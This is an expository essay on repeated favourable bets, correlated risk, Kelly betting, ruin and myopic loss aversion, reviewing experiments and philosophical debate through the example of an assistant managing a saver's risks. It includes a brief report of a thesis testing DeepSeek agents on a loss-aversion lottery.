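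Samuelson made the point with an insurance company. When it doubles the number of ships it insures, it doubles the most it can lose. Each owner becomes safer only if the number of owners doubles as well, since each then holds a smaller share of more ships. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Those bets also gain $50 on average and have the same 0.04% chance of a net loss, but their standard deviation is $15 and they cannot lose more than $100. *General Proof that Diversification Pays* (Samuelson, 1967) begins from the corresponding rule for investments, that splitting a fixed sum equally over independent, identical investments leaves the average gain unchanged and minimises the variance. Every expected utility maximiser accepts a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough, because her utility function is almost straight over a short enough range.

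An assistant has to know whether a person is splitting a fixed sum or adding risks together. Ruth splits a fixed sum when she spreads her savings over many companies. When she declines warranties on her washing machine, laptop and boiler, she adds risks together, and the most she could have to pay in a year goes up with each one. Declining all three is still a good idea for most people, because the sums are small enough that they can afford the total.

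The chance of a net loss is also a poor basis for a decision on its own. Samuelson considered a rule of always taking whichever option will more probably leave you better off. The rule favors his colleague's 100 tosses, but it also favors the two tosses he refused, and a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. It can even produce circular preferences. Suppose X has a 51% chance of winning $10 and a 49% chance of losing $1,000, Y does nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing $10 and a 49% chance of winning $1,000. Under the rule, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z beats X, because X does better than Z only when X wins $10 and Z loses $10, which happens about 26% of the time. An assistant that told Ruth only that she was 99.96% likely to come out ahead would be leaving out the size of the loss, which is what she cares about.

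### Bets that go wrong together

All the figures so far assume independent tosses. If every pair of bets has correlation ρ, the variance of the total of n bets is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of one bet. With n = 100 and ρ of only 0.1, the last factor is 10.9, so the standard deviation rises from $1,500 to about $4,950. The average total is still $5,000, but that is now 1.01 standard deviations above zero. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a net loss rises from 0.04% to about 16%.

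Adding more bets hardly reduces the chance of a net loss, which settles at about 15% as n grows because the shared part of the risk grows as fast as the average gain. The exact figure depends on where the correlation comes from. If the coin wins 66% of the time in good years and 34% in bad ones, and each kind of year is equally likely, the correlation is still 0.1. But the bets roughly break even in a bad year, and the overall chance of a net loss is about 22%.

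At a λ of 2.5, the correlated bundle is still worth about +4,400 to Ruth, so she should accept it. But if she loses, she loses about $2,600 on average, compared with $350 when the tosses were independent, and that is much more to find at short notice. Her actual risks are probably correlated too, since a recession can threaten her job and her savings at once.

Stefánsson's example of a favourable bet is declining a two-year warranty on a laptop. He conjectures that most people would decline it if they were buying 100 laptops for a firm, because the savings would almost certainly exceed the cost of repairs. He assumes that the laptops break down independently, which is reasonable if the manufacturer checks quality thoroughly, but a faulty batch would make many of them likely to fail together.

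A long sequence of gambles can be acceptable even when the rounds depend on one another. In one of Hammarlid's examples, a player wins $2 or loses $1 on each round, and the chance of winning is 1 in 2 after a win but 7 in 24 after a loss. The player loses 12.5 cents on average in a round that follows a loss, but gains about 10.5 cents a round in the long run. A long enough sequence is acceptable only to people whose pain from losses grows at a rate below 0.0685 per dollar. If the rounds were independent with the same long-run odds, the limit would be about 0.104.

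### Stakes that are a share of wealth

A warranty costs the same whether the year has gone well or badly. But with savings in shares, each year's gain or loss is a percentage of what is left from the year before, so the results multiply.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) uses a coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each round multiplies wealth by 1.05 on average, so after 100 rounds average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails is left with 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of her money. She needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, so about 86% of players lose. More than half of the average comes from runs with 71 or more heads, which happen about once in 62,000 times. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) quotes Chernoff and Moses's decision theory textbook, which advises repeating any game with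 a favourable expected value, and points out that this advice is wrong for a game like this one.

Samuelson's condition is hard to meet with a fixed $100 bet but easy to meet here. A person with logarithmic utility refuses a single round because the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6 is about −0.053. The stake is proportional to her wealth, so she refuses at every level of wealth, and the theorem correctly implies that she should refuse any number of rounds.

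*Sleeping Kelly* contrasts playing in sequence with playing many independent games in parallel. Playing in parallel is a very good bet. If a player divides her money equally over 100 separate coins in each round, the average gain per round is still 5%, but the standard deviation falls from 45% to 4.5%. Over 100 rounds, the typical player ends up with about 120 times her starting money.

If only one coin is available, she can stake less. The Kelly rule is to stake the share of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this coin that share is a quarter each round, which leaves the typical player 86% richer after 100 rounds instead of nearly wiped out. Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, explains that a player who stakes too much can lose too much in a bad run to recover, and that the rule implicitly assumes logarithmic utility.

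That assumption matters when software applies the rule for somebody. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) notes that the rule loses its justification over only a few bets, because good and bad luck have no time to even out. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that a player who follows the rule is virtually certain to end up ahead of one with a different strategy if both play long enough, but denied that this makes the rule best for everybody. A risk-neutral player would stake everything in every round, and a very cautious one would stake much less than a quarter. An assistant that manages Ruth's savings by the Kelly rule has therefore chosen an attitude to risk for her.

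### Ruin and rare, large losses

Ruth cannot collect the $5,000 if she runs out of money on the way. Suppose she can spare $500 and has to stop when it is gone. Let q be the chance that she ever falls $100 below where she is now. The next toss has a 50% chance of taking her there and a 50% chance of putting her $200 up, from which she would have to fall by $100 three times, so q = 0.5 + 0.5q³, which gives q ≈ 0.618. The chance of ever losing all $500 is q⁵, about 9%, and nearly all of that danger comes in the early tosses. With $1,000 to spare, it is under 1%. The 0.04% figure applies only to somebody who can keep playing whatever happens. Samuelson made the same point about the casinos of Monte Carlo, which set the odds in their own favour and can make ruin less likely but never impossible.

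The loss on a coin toss is limited. Suppose Ruth can instead drop an insurance policy that costs $150 a year and covers a one-in-10,000 chance of owing $1,000,000. On average she gains 150 − 100 = $50, the same as with the coin. With a λ of 2.5, she values dropping it at about −100. If she makes 100 independent decisions like this, she has a 99% chance of being $15,000 better off and a 1% chance of owing nearly a million dollars. The bundle has the same average gain as 100 tosses, $5,000, but she values it at about −9,800, so bundling barely helps her. An assistant that relied on the average and a normal curve would miss this.

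Some losses follow fat-tailed distributions, in which losses have no useful upper limit and extreme ones happen far more often than a normal curve suggests. If the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^−1.5, for example, the variance is infinite, and the typical spread of the total grows about 21-fold over 100 bets instead of tenfold. Hammarlid's main theorem for independent bets excludes such cases by assumption. Lippman and Mamer, in *When Many Wrongs Make a Right* (1988), also had to limit the bets and how bad a loss can feel to conclude that a cautious person would take on many of these risks alone. They found that she would more readily join a large syndicate, which splits each loss among its members. Ordinary fire and liability insurance already spreads Ruth's losses this way, which is a good reason for her assistant to keep the large policies while declining the warranties.

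### When the assistant has the odds wrong

The coin stops being favourable if it wins less than a third of the time. Suppose the assistant believes the chance of winning is 50% when it is really 30%. One play then loses $10 on average instead of gaining $50. Over 100 plays, the average result is a loss of $1,000 instead of a gain of $5,000, and the chance of a net loss is about 78%. The assistant would accept 100 plays much more confidently than one, because it would calculate that they are almost safe.

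Mistakes in the assistant's probability estimates partly cancel if they are independent. If each estimate is off by about 10 percentage points in a random direction, the expected total of 100 bets shifts by about $300 up or down. If every estimate is off by the same amount in the same direction, the shift is about $3,000. Being unsure by 10 points about odds that all the bets share has the same effect as a correlation of 0.04 between them, and raises the chance of a net loss from 0.04% to about 7%.

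Software is especially likely to repeat the same mistake. A person who judges warranties by mood will be too optimistic on some days and too pessimistic on others, but an assistant that underestimates how often washing machines break will also underestimate how often dishwashers and boilers do. If many people use the same assistant, they share its mistake.

The assistant's own choices make this worse, since it only accepts bets that look good to it. Suppose it considers 100 offers that each have an average gain of zero, and its estimates are off by about $50 in either direction. About half of the offers will look favourable, by $40 on average, so it will accept about 50 of them and expect to make about $2,000. On average it will make nothing, even though its errors were independent and balanced. A cautious assistant would therefore shrink its estimates towards zero before adding them up,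 and require a larger estimated gain when it has little evidence about a kind of decision.

Samuelson's colleague could not learn whether the coin was biased, since he would hear only the final result. Ruth's assistant can compare the outcome of each decision with what it expected, so it might discover a shared error. This works quite well for breakdowns and delayed trains, which happen often enough to count, but the assistant would learn almost nothing about a one-in-10,000 loss from a year's experience.

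## Myopic loss aversion: how often investors look changes what they accept

Ruth's position with her savings in shares is much like her position with the coin. Shares gain money on average but lose it in many individual months, so how they look to her depends on her evaluation period, the length of time over which she totals gains and losses before judging them. Myopic loss aversion is loss aversion combined with a short evaluation period. It is narrow bracketing over time, because someone who looks often notices many small losses that later gains would have made up for.

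### Why a good investment looks bad up close

Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, imagine an investor with Ruth's λ of 2.5 who can buy a risky asset or a safe one. The risky asset returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, roughly like shares, and the safe one pays a sure 1%. The table shows what $100 in each is worth to her, depending on how long she waits before totalling the result. It assumes that returns follow a normal curve, are independent from one period to the next, and don't compound.

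| Evaluation period | Average gain on shares | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Worth of shares to Ruth | Worth of the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.67 | $5.77 | 45% | −2.3 | +0.08 |
| One year | $8 | $20 | 34% | +1.1 | +1 |
| Five years | $40 | $45 | 19% | +33 | +5 |
| Ten years | $80 | $63 | 10% | +75 | +10 |

Over a month, the average gain on shares is tiny next to the usual swing, so Ruth sees something close to a fair coin flip, which she rejects because losses count two and a half times as much as gains. Over a year, the average gain is twelve times as large, but the standard deviation is only about three and a half times as large because it grows with the square root of time. The two assets are then almost equally good to her. Over five years, she clearly prefers shares. If she checks every month, her twelve judgments of shares average −2.3 each, about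 −28 over the year. If she checks once, a year of shares is worth +1.1 to her, though her bank balance at the end is the same either way.

An investor's evaluation period is different from her planning horizon, which is how long she means to keep the money invested. Benartzi and Thaler compare two investors. One invests his bonus each January to pay for a Christmas holiday. The other is saving for a retirement 30 years away but judges her portfolio once a year. Both judge one year's gains and losses at a time, so they will choose almost the same mix of assets.

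Robert Merton and Samuelson showed in 1969 that if share returns follow a random walk, an investor whose utility is a power function of wealth should hold the same proportion of shares at 35 as at 64. So a longer horizon doesn't by itself mean that everybody should hold more shares. Shares become more attractive to Ruth further down the table because she is loss averse and losses are rarer when returns are totalled over longer periods.

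### How often investors would have to look

Between 1926 and 1990, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation and short-term government bills less than 1%. In 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out that ordinary risk aversion could hardly explain the gap, because investors would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 30. Someone with a coefficient of 30 would be as happy with a sure $51,209 as with an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. The gap became known as the equity premium puzzle.

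Benartzi and Thaler gave an imaginary investor the preferences that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992, including a λ of 2.25, and asked how often she would have to evaluate her portfolio to find shares and bonds equally attractive. For each evaluation period from 1 to 18 months, they drew 10,000 returns at random from the monthly records for 1926 to 1990 and calculated how much she would value the resulting distribution. Before adjusting for inflation, she found shares and five-year bonds equally attractive when she evaluated them every 11 to 12 months. When they adjusted for inflation or replaced bonds with treasury bills, the period was between 9 and 12 months.

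Some evaluation period was bound to make the two assets equally attractive, so the explanation is convincing only if a year is a plausible period. It is plausible because people file taxes and get their fullest account statements once a year. The imaginary investor, evaluating her holdings once a year, would keep about half her money in shares. That was also the most common split in TIAA-CREF, then the largest retirement plan of its kind in the United States.

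The answer depends heavily on λ. When Benartzi and Thaler replaced the curved value function with straight lines and used accurate probabilities, a λ of 2.25 gave 8 months, and they needed a λ of 2.77 to get back to 12 months. In the simplified model behind the table above, the average λ of 1.955 from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues gives between six and seven months, and the 1.54 that Zeif and Yechiam found for losses of $100 gives less than three. Frequent looking could still explain much of the premium at those values, but investors would have to look more than once a year, so the period would no longer match the tax year.

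Benartzi and Thaler also calculated how large the premium would need to be if investors looked less often. The actual premium in their data was 6.5 percentage points a year, which fits annual evaluation. It would fall to 4.65 points if investors evaluated every two years, 3.0 if every five, and 1.4 if every twenty. They called the difference between 6.5 and 1.4 "the price of excessive vigilance". It is an estimate of what a patient investor gains because others are impatient, and it would shrink if many people became patient.

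Pension funds and endowments own much of the stock market, and Benartzi and Thaler argued that myopic loss aversion affects them too, because the people who run them react to a bad quarter. A pension manager has to report results regularly and doesn't expect to hold the job forever, so a fund with no end date can still be invested as though it had only a few years. Anyone who manages money for somebody else may feel the same pressure, which is one reason it matters how often an AI assistant reports to its user.

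### Nine rounds of a lottery

Benartzi and Thaler inferred the evaluation period from market prices. In 1997, Gneezy and Potters set it directly in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, using a design that most later studies copied. In each of nine rounds, a participant received some money and chose how much of it to bet. The bet had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two in three chance of losing it. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other chose its bets for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The group that evaluated more often took less risk.

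Loss aversion alone can produce this. In one round with a stake of $100, the bet is worth

(1/3) × 250 − (2/3) × λ × 100 = 83.3 − 66.7λ

so a person accepts it only if her λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds she can win none, one, two or all of them:

| Wins in three rounds | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$300 | 8/27 |
| 1 | +$50 | 12/27 |
| 2 | +$400 | 6/27 |
| 3 | +$750 | 1/27 |

One win covers two losses, so the chance of ending with a loss falls from 67% to 30%. The three rounds together are worth (3,750 − 2,400λ) ÷ 27, which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. Someone with a λ between 1.25 and 1.56 therefore refuses one round but accepts three rounds counted together. Someone below 1.25 accepts both, and Ruth, at 2.5, refuses both.

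That range is narrow and excludes the average λ of 1.955. Straight-line values also predict that people bet all of their money or none of it, because doubling the stake doubles the value of the bet, whether good or bad, but real participants bet part of it. The calculation shows why grouping rounds helps but is too crude to predict how much anyone will bet. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, used the full version of prospect theory with a λ of 1.6 and found the same pattern. A stake of 100 was worth −2.2 in one round and +4.3 over three.

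People in the three-round group saw their results less often, and each of their decisions covered three rounds, so they could not react to a loss straight away. In most versions of the experiment, they still saw the result of each round, including any losses, but all three results arrived together.

The effect also shows up in prices. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003) let participants trade risky assets with one another and found significantly higher prices when traders got less frequent feedback and had less freedom to change their portfolios. Benartzi and Thaler's argument depends on such an effect on prices, because a habit that some people have matters for the stock market only if trading doesn't cancel it out.

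### Professional traders and real funds

Students betting small sums may not behave like people who invest for a living. Michael Haigh and John List ran the Gneezy and Potters lottery with professional traders in 2005 and found myopic loss aversion among them too. Larson, List and Metcalfe observed traders in their daily work. In *Myopic Loss Aversion*, they described their study as the first evidence from a natural field experiment that professional traders show myopic loss aversion. Participants in a natural field experiment do their usual task without knowing that researchers are studying them, which removes the worry that they are performing for an experimenter. The study's returns were also more realistic than the lottery's. But as Schwaiger and colleagues point out, the field studies changed several features of the original design at once, so it is hard to say which mattered.

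Ordinary savers are closer to Ruth's case than traders are. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real index funds, which held American shares, international shares, American bonds and money-market assets. A year later, each participant received the value of their portfolio. Half of them got a weekly email with a link to their latest return, and $1 each time they clicked it promptly. The other half got an email every six months and $20 for each click. The experimenters also varied whether people saw a return for each fund or one for the whole portfolio, and whether charts of past performance showed one-year or five-year returns.

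Neither less frequent reports nor a single figure for the whole portfolio made people take more risk overall. People who expected a report every six months put 0.03 percentage points less into shares than people who expected one every week, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 3.6 points. In a 1997 experiment, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues had found an increase of 28.7 points when people saw yearly instead of monthly returns. The estimated effect of reporting a single figure was −1.7 points.

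The experiment ran in 2008, but the financial crisis doesn't explain the result. The main measure was how people first divided their money, and 94% of participants had done this by 14 July, two months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The experiment is weaker in how much the two groups differed in what they saw. People in the six-month group opened the return report only 1.5 times on average, but they also logged in about 16 times without being asked, and each time they saw their current balance. About 80% of participants also owned shares outside the experiment. A person who already follows the market may not expect to look less often because one website sends her fewer emails. The experiment is therefore quite a good test of what happens when a financial firm sends fewer reports, but a weak test of how people respond to looking less.

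Beshears and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in 2013 to find out why their result differed from earlier ones. They reproduced the Gneezy and Potters effect with the original lottery, in which people gain 250% or lose everything they bet. The effect disappeared when they changed the outcomes to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, keeping the dollars at risk the same, and when they used the historical returns of American shares. It also disappeared with the original lottery when people had to wait for their results, with one group seeing a result each week for three weeks and the other seeing only the total at the end.

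### Why the results differ

The 2013 experiment suggested that myopic loss aversion might be a product of an unusual all-or-nothing lottery, which would undermine a large literature. Schwaiger and colleagues tested this with 2,245 students at universities in the Netherlands and Austria and registered their main analyses in advance. They ran the original design and five variations. In each, one group chose and saw results every round, and another did so every three rounds. In the compounding versions, people started with a single sum and carried their gains and losses forward.

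| Possible returns | Rounds | Compounding | Extra share invested by the three-round group | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.6 points | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 10.2 points | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.0 points | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 points | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 5.9 points | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 11.8 points | 0.42 |

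Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The three-round group invested significantly more in all six versions. Beshears and colleagues had found no effect with the same returns and compounding as the version in the fourth row of the table. Schwaiger and colleagues analysed their data in 13,824 ways, and 99.8% of the analyses gave a significant effect. The effect looks smaller in most versions than in the original design, but the differences between versions were not statistically reliable.

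Small samples are the most likely explanation for the conflicting laboratory results. Milder returns also reduce the advantage of grouping rounds. With gains of 25% and losses of 10%, the prospect theory values of one round and three rounds are about −0.3 and +0.6 per 100 invested, compared with −2.2 and +4.3 in the original. A small study could easily miss an effect that small, and most earlier studies were small.

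Sample size does not explain the result of the year-long experiment, which ruled out any effect above 3.6 points. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that weekly and half-yearly returns may not have differed enough, that choosing among four funds with familiar names is unlike choosing between one risky asset and cash, and that the four treatments may have interfered with one another. Decisions spread over a year may also feel different from decisions made one after another. I give this last possibility the most weight because a delay removed the effect in 2013, and because the Dutch and Austrian students finished their task in about ten minutes, which left them no time to forget a loss or get used to it.

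### Charts of the long run

An adviser can also lengthen the evaluation period by showing people how an investment has performed over many years. In a 1999 experiment by the two economists who proposed myopic loss aversion, people who saw simulated 30-year returns put 19 to 41 percentage points more into shares than people who saw one-year returns.

Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle*, repeated this online with 198 people who owned shares, bonds or funds. Every participant was investing for 30 years, but the charts showed average annual returns over periods of one to 30 years. Participants put roughly half of their money into shares when they saw one-year returns, and more as the period grew, until the proportion levelled off at about 15 years. In a later round that varied the type of chart, participants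 who saw a smooth probability curve put about 60% into shares whatever period it covered.

In the year-long experiment, the five-year charts raised the amount people put into American shares by 4.2 points, as loss aversion predicts, but lowered the amount in international shares by 6.2 points. The drop is puzzling because Beshears and colleagues calculated that an investor with prospect theory preferences would have valued all four kinds of asset more highly after seeing the five-year charts. They think people were reacting to the best returns in each chart. In the one-year chart, the best return on international shares was twice the best return on American shares, but in the five-year chart it was only 1.2 times as large. People seem to respond to whatever stands out in a chart, as well as to how many losses it contains.

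Wesslen and colleagues scored each choice by its expected return, which made 100% in shares the correct answer, as it would be for a risk-neutral investor. A cautious person who understood the 30-year chart perfectly could still want some bonds, and they would have scored her choice as a mistake.

### When the total looks worse

Seeing the possible totals makes people more willing to take a repeated bet only when the bet is favourable. Researchers repeated the 1999 gambles online with 144 people and added bets that lose money on average. Participants chose between a sure amount and many plays of a bet, shown either as a description of one play and the number of plays or as a chart of the possible totals. When the bet was favourable, 34% took it after seeing the description and 72% after seeing the chart. The figures were 42% and 8% when the bet could win or lose but lost money on average,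 and 43% and 11% when it could only lose. In both unfavourable cases the sure loss was smaller than the bet's average loss, so the chart moved people towards the option with the higher expected value in all three cases.

A second experiment with 291 people tested whether reminding people how many plays there were was enough to change their choices. One group saw a block of coloured dots for every single play, and chose much like the people who read the description. Only the chart of totals changed people's choices. If Ruth is like them, telling her that she will face thirty warranties this year would do less than showing her what thirty warranties are likely to cost. But only the favourable bets could pay out real money, and only for ten participants, so the choices about losses were hypothetical.

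Looking at totals can also make a favourable bet look worse, because combining bets does not always lower the chance of a loss. Suppose a shop offers to cover a 5% chance of a $195 repair for $10. A customer who declines is $10 better off 95% of the time and $185 worse off 5% of the time, an average gain of 25 cents. If she declines two such offers, her chance of a net loss rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

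With straight-line loss aversion, the higher chance of a loss never makes two bets worth less together than apart, because a gain on one can only reduce a loss on the other. That can change if people become less sensitive to further gains and losses as the amounts grow. In 2005, Thomas Langer and Martin Weber accounted for this, and for the way people misweigh probabilities, in a theory that Schwaiger and colleagues describe as extending myopic loss aversion to "myopic prospect theory".

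Suppose the person offered the repair cover has a λ of 1.4, weighs probabilities accurately and has the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Declining one offer is worth about +0.3 to her, so she declines. Declining two, counted together, is worth about −0.6, so she buys the cover. This is because the second $10 she saves feels smaller than the first, and saving $10 hardly reduces the pain of losing $185. If she also gives too much weight to small probabilities, she may buy the cover even for one repair, so the direction in which counting the offers together changes her choice depends on which of these tendencies is stronger.

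Household insurance typically involves rare losses much larger than the usual gain. The lottery in most of the experiments was quite different, because a loss was the usual result and one win covered two losses. The evidence that grouping makes people bolder comes mostly from bets like that lottery, so an assistant cannot assume that Ruth will want fewer warranties once she sees them added up.

### DeepSeek plays the lottery

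Very little of this research involves AI. In a student thesis at Utrecht University, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, Wang (2025) ran the Gneezy and Potters design with people, with agents built on a DeepSeek language model, and with people who could take advice from DeepSeek. People working alone and the agents both took less risk when feedback was frequent. The pattern was unclear when people worked with the model. Those who accepted its advice tended to stick more closely to what they were already doing, while those who rejected it took more risk with frequent feedback, the reverse of myopic loss aversion. Wang suggests that the second group was reacting against advice from an algorithm.

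This is thin evidence, because it comes from a single student thesis on one company's model and has not gone through journal review. People also chose whether to accept the advice, so the two groups may have differed before they received it. The Gneezy and Potters experiment is also famous, so a language model was probably trained on many accounts of it. An agent that bets less when it gets frequent feedback may be repeating the published result, which would not tell us how it would handle Ruth's savings or what its general attitude to risk is. The finding is still a reason to test an assistant before trusting it to take the long view, because a model that can easily calculate the three-round total may choose as though it had seen only one round.

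## Is refusing good bets one at a time an error or a preference?

An assistant that takes the long view helps Ruth only if her refusals are mistakes by her own standards. She turns down a coin that wins $200 or loses $100, yet she would accept a hundred of them. One argument that this is an error runs as follows:

1. Ruth's separate choices will in fact be combined, because their gains and losses all reach the same bank account.
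2. What matters to her is the total.
3. Her separate choices produce a total that she would turn down if somebody showed her the alternatives whole.
4. So at least some of her separate choices are mistakes.

In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) tell managers that economists and decision analysts treat risk aversion as a preference, when in many cases it is a mistake that managers could correct by reflecting more. According to Stefánsson, Daniel Kahneman had no doubt that a person offered the bundle of coin bets should take it.

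### Do the choices combine, and into what?

Ruth's choices combine most clearly when they involve small sums of money. A $200 win in June makes up for a $100 loss in March. Other outcomes don't offset each other this way. If a cheap train fare makes her miss her sister's wedding, the $300 she saved on warranties that year does not make up for it.

It matters less whether anyone will offer Ruth the same coin flip again, because even a one-off bet combines with the other risks she faces that year, such as those to her pay and savings. When she considers these risks together, she accepts even a single flip.

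Whether Ruth would reject the combined result of her refusals depends on the numbers. With the coin she would, since she accepts even two plays when she counts them together. But she refuses to drop one insurance policy that costs $150 and covers a one-in-10,000 chance of owing $1,000,000, and she also refuses to drop a hundred such policies, so an assistant has no inconsistency to point out there.

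The case for calling it an error is strongest when the separate choices add up to a dominated option, as they did for the people who chose A with D in the 1981 problem and ended up $10 worse off at the same odds. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give a comparable example from retail energy markets, where suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues are sceptical of most claims that people choose wrongly, but they accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer thinks of them.

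Ruth's options can't be ranked that way. If she refuses a hundred coins, she has $0 for certain, and if she accepts them, she has a one in 2,300 chance of losing money. An extremely cautious person could prefer the $0, so the case against Ruth depends on her liking the bundle herself.

### Losses that hurt when they happen

Someone defending Ruth could deny that only the total matters to her. Whelan quotes Samuelson's colleague as saying that one toss was not enough to make him reasonably sure that the law of averages would favour him, and there he was thinking of his final total. But his remark about feeling the loss more than the gain may be about what losing feels like. If so, the hurt is an outcome of the bet for him, as the money is. Stefánsson agrees that refusing the single bet seems rational for someone who feels the loss of $100 more strongly than the joy of winning $200.

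Suppose that Ruth minds each $100 loss as much as she would mind having $250 less, and values each $200 win at $200. If she takes one coin bet a day for a hundred days and sees every result, she will see about fifty losses. The series is then worth 100 × (−25) = −2,500 to her, even though it leaves her $5,000 richer on average. If somebody else tosses all the coins and tells her only the total, the series is worth about +5,000 to her, because the total is almost certain to be a gain. She can therefore refuse the daily bets and accept the single total without contradicting herself. To show that she is inconsistent, somebody would have to find that she accepts all hundred bets even when she will see every result.

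She can work out what this defence costs her. Each refusal costs her $50 on average and spares her an even chance of a bad day, so she is paying $100 for each bad day she avoids. Some people would still refuse the bets once they knew this, and others would not.

It also depends on her actually having the feeling. A λ that researchers estimate from choices on a screen reflects, at best, how much a person expects a loss to hurt. If an assistant declines the warranties, keeps the savings in a separate account and pays for repairs from it, a repair bill might feel quite different to Ruth from a lost bet. Her washing machine would still be broken, but the money to fix it would come from a fund set aside for repairs.

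### Small brackets as self-control

A person may also bracket narrowly on purpose. The economists Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger have modelled how people use goals to control themselves. Somebody who wants to run 35 kilometres a week could set a weekly goal or a daily goal of five kilometres. With the weekly goal, she can make up the distance after a day of illness, but she can also skip today by promising to run tomorrow, and then do the same tomorrow. The daily goal removes that excuse, but she will miss it more often through bad luck.

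The same trade-off arises with money. A gambler may allow himself to lose $50 in an evening and then go home. If he judged the whole year together, tonight's losses would always look recoverable, and he would have no reason to stop at $50. Because he would keep betting without that limit, judging each evening separately leaves him with a better total for the year.

Self-control seems a weaker reason for Ruth to buy warranties, since declining one is not much of a temptation, but it could still apply if she spends whatever is in her account. The $300 she saves by declining the warranties would then be gone when the boiler fails, and she would have to borrow. Buying them would work as a form of saving that she cannot spend. An assistant that looked at her year as a whole without knowing this would recommend declining the warranties, and that advice would leave her worse off. If it knew, it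 could offer to put the $300 out of her reach instead, which would serve the same purpose for less money.

Someone who uses narrow bracketing for self-control has reason to keep doing so only while the temptation lasts, whereas someone who uses it to avoid the hurt of losses has reason to continue as long as losses hurt them.

### Which answer should change?

Suppose neither defence applies to Ruth. She doesn't much mind losses as they come and doesn't need protecting from herself, but she still refuses a bet on one coin flip and accepts a hundred of them. If she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she could reach, then by Samuelson's theorem she can't be maximising expected utility. This doesn't show that refusing the single bet is the mistake, because she could also become consistent by refusing the hundred.

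Infante and colleagues make the same point with a version of the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. People first choose between a certain $500,000 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. This violates expected utility theory, because the second problem only removes an 89% chance of $500,000 from both options in the first. A person can remove the conflict by being bolder in the first choice or more cautious in the second, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer either.

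Ruth has a better reason to choose than that. To become consistent by refusing the bundle, she would have to turn down a gamble that almost never loses money. Most people would rather accept the single coin flip. But someone with $3,000 in the bank might reconsider the bundle, because it could lose $10,000 at worst, and refuse it instead. The sensible way to resolve the same inconsistency therefore differs between the two people.

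### What the long view does to theories that allow caution

Some philosophers conclude from such cases that expected utility theory is too strict. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is the best-known alternative theory of rational choice. It starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p, as with r(p) = p², so improvements she is unlikely to reach count for less.

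Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies this to Samuelson's colleague, assuming that he values money in a straight line. One coin is worth

−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

to him, the same as to Ruth with her λ of 2.5. Since p² is the chance of succeeding on two independent tries, the formula gives the average of the worse of two tries at the gamble. Bad luck on both tries becomes rarer as the coins accumulate. Two coins together are worth −12.50, three are worth about +9, and a hundred are worth about $4,150 (Thoma gives $4,004.56). The colleague refused one coin and was willing to accept a hundred, so Buchak's theory seems to make sense of him without calling him irrational.

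Thoma argues that it does so only by treating the single coin bet as though it were the only risk he would ever face. She assumes that a rational person should try to choose as they would if they had all of their life's decisions in front of them, which decision theorists call the grand-world problem. She also assumes that this person is resolute, meaning that they pick the best plan at the outset and carry it out. A resolute person offered the coin bet on each of a hundred days sees that the best plan is to accept every time, so they accept each day.

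The same holds for non-financial decisions, because Buchak's r applies to a single scale of utility. Thoma imagines someone who can cycle to work and arrive on time, or take a train that might make her late or might leave her time for a coffee. If the utilities match those of the coin, she cycles on both days when she considers two together, but takes the train every day when she considers three. Over a lifetime of small gambles, the value of each one approaches its expected utility, so a cautious person who follows Buchak's theory chooses almost like someone who maximises expected utility. Her caution makes a real difference only in imaginary cases where she faces one gamble and nothing else.

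Defenders of the theory can drop either assumption, but either change creates a problem. They could let people choose how many decisions to consider together. The commuter is then rational whether she cycles or takes the train, and we can no longer use her r, which Buchak meant to represent how prudent or venturesome she is, to predict what she will do or work out what she should do.

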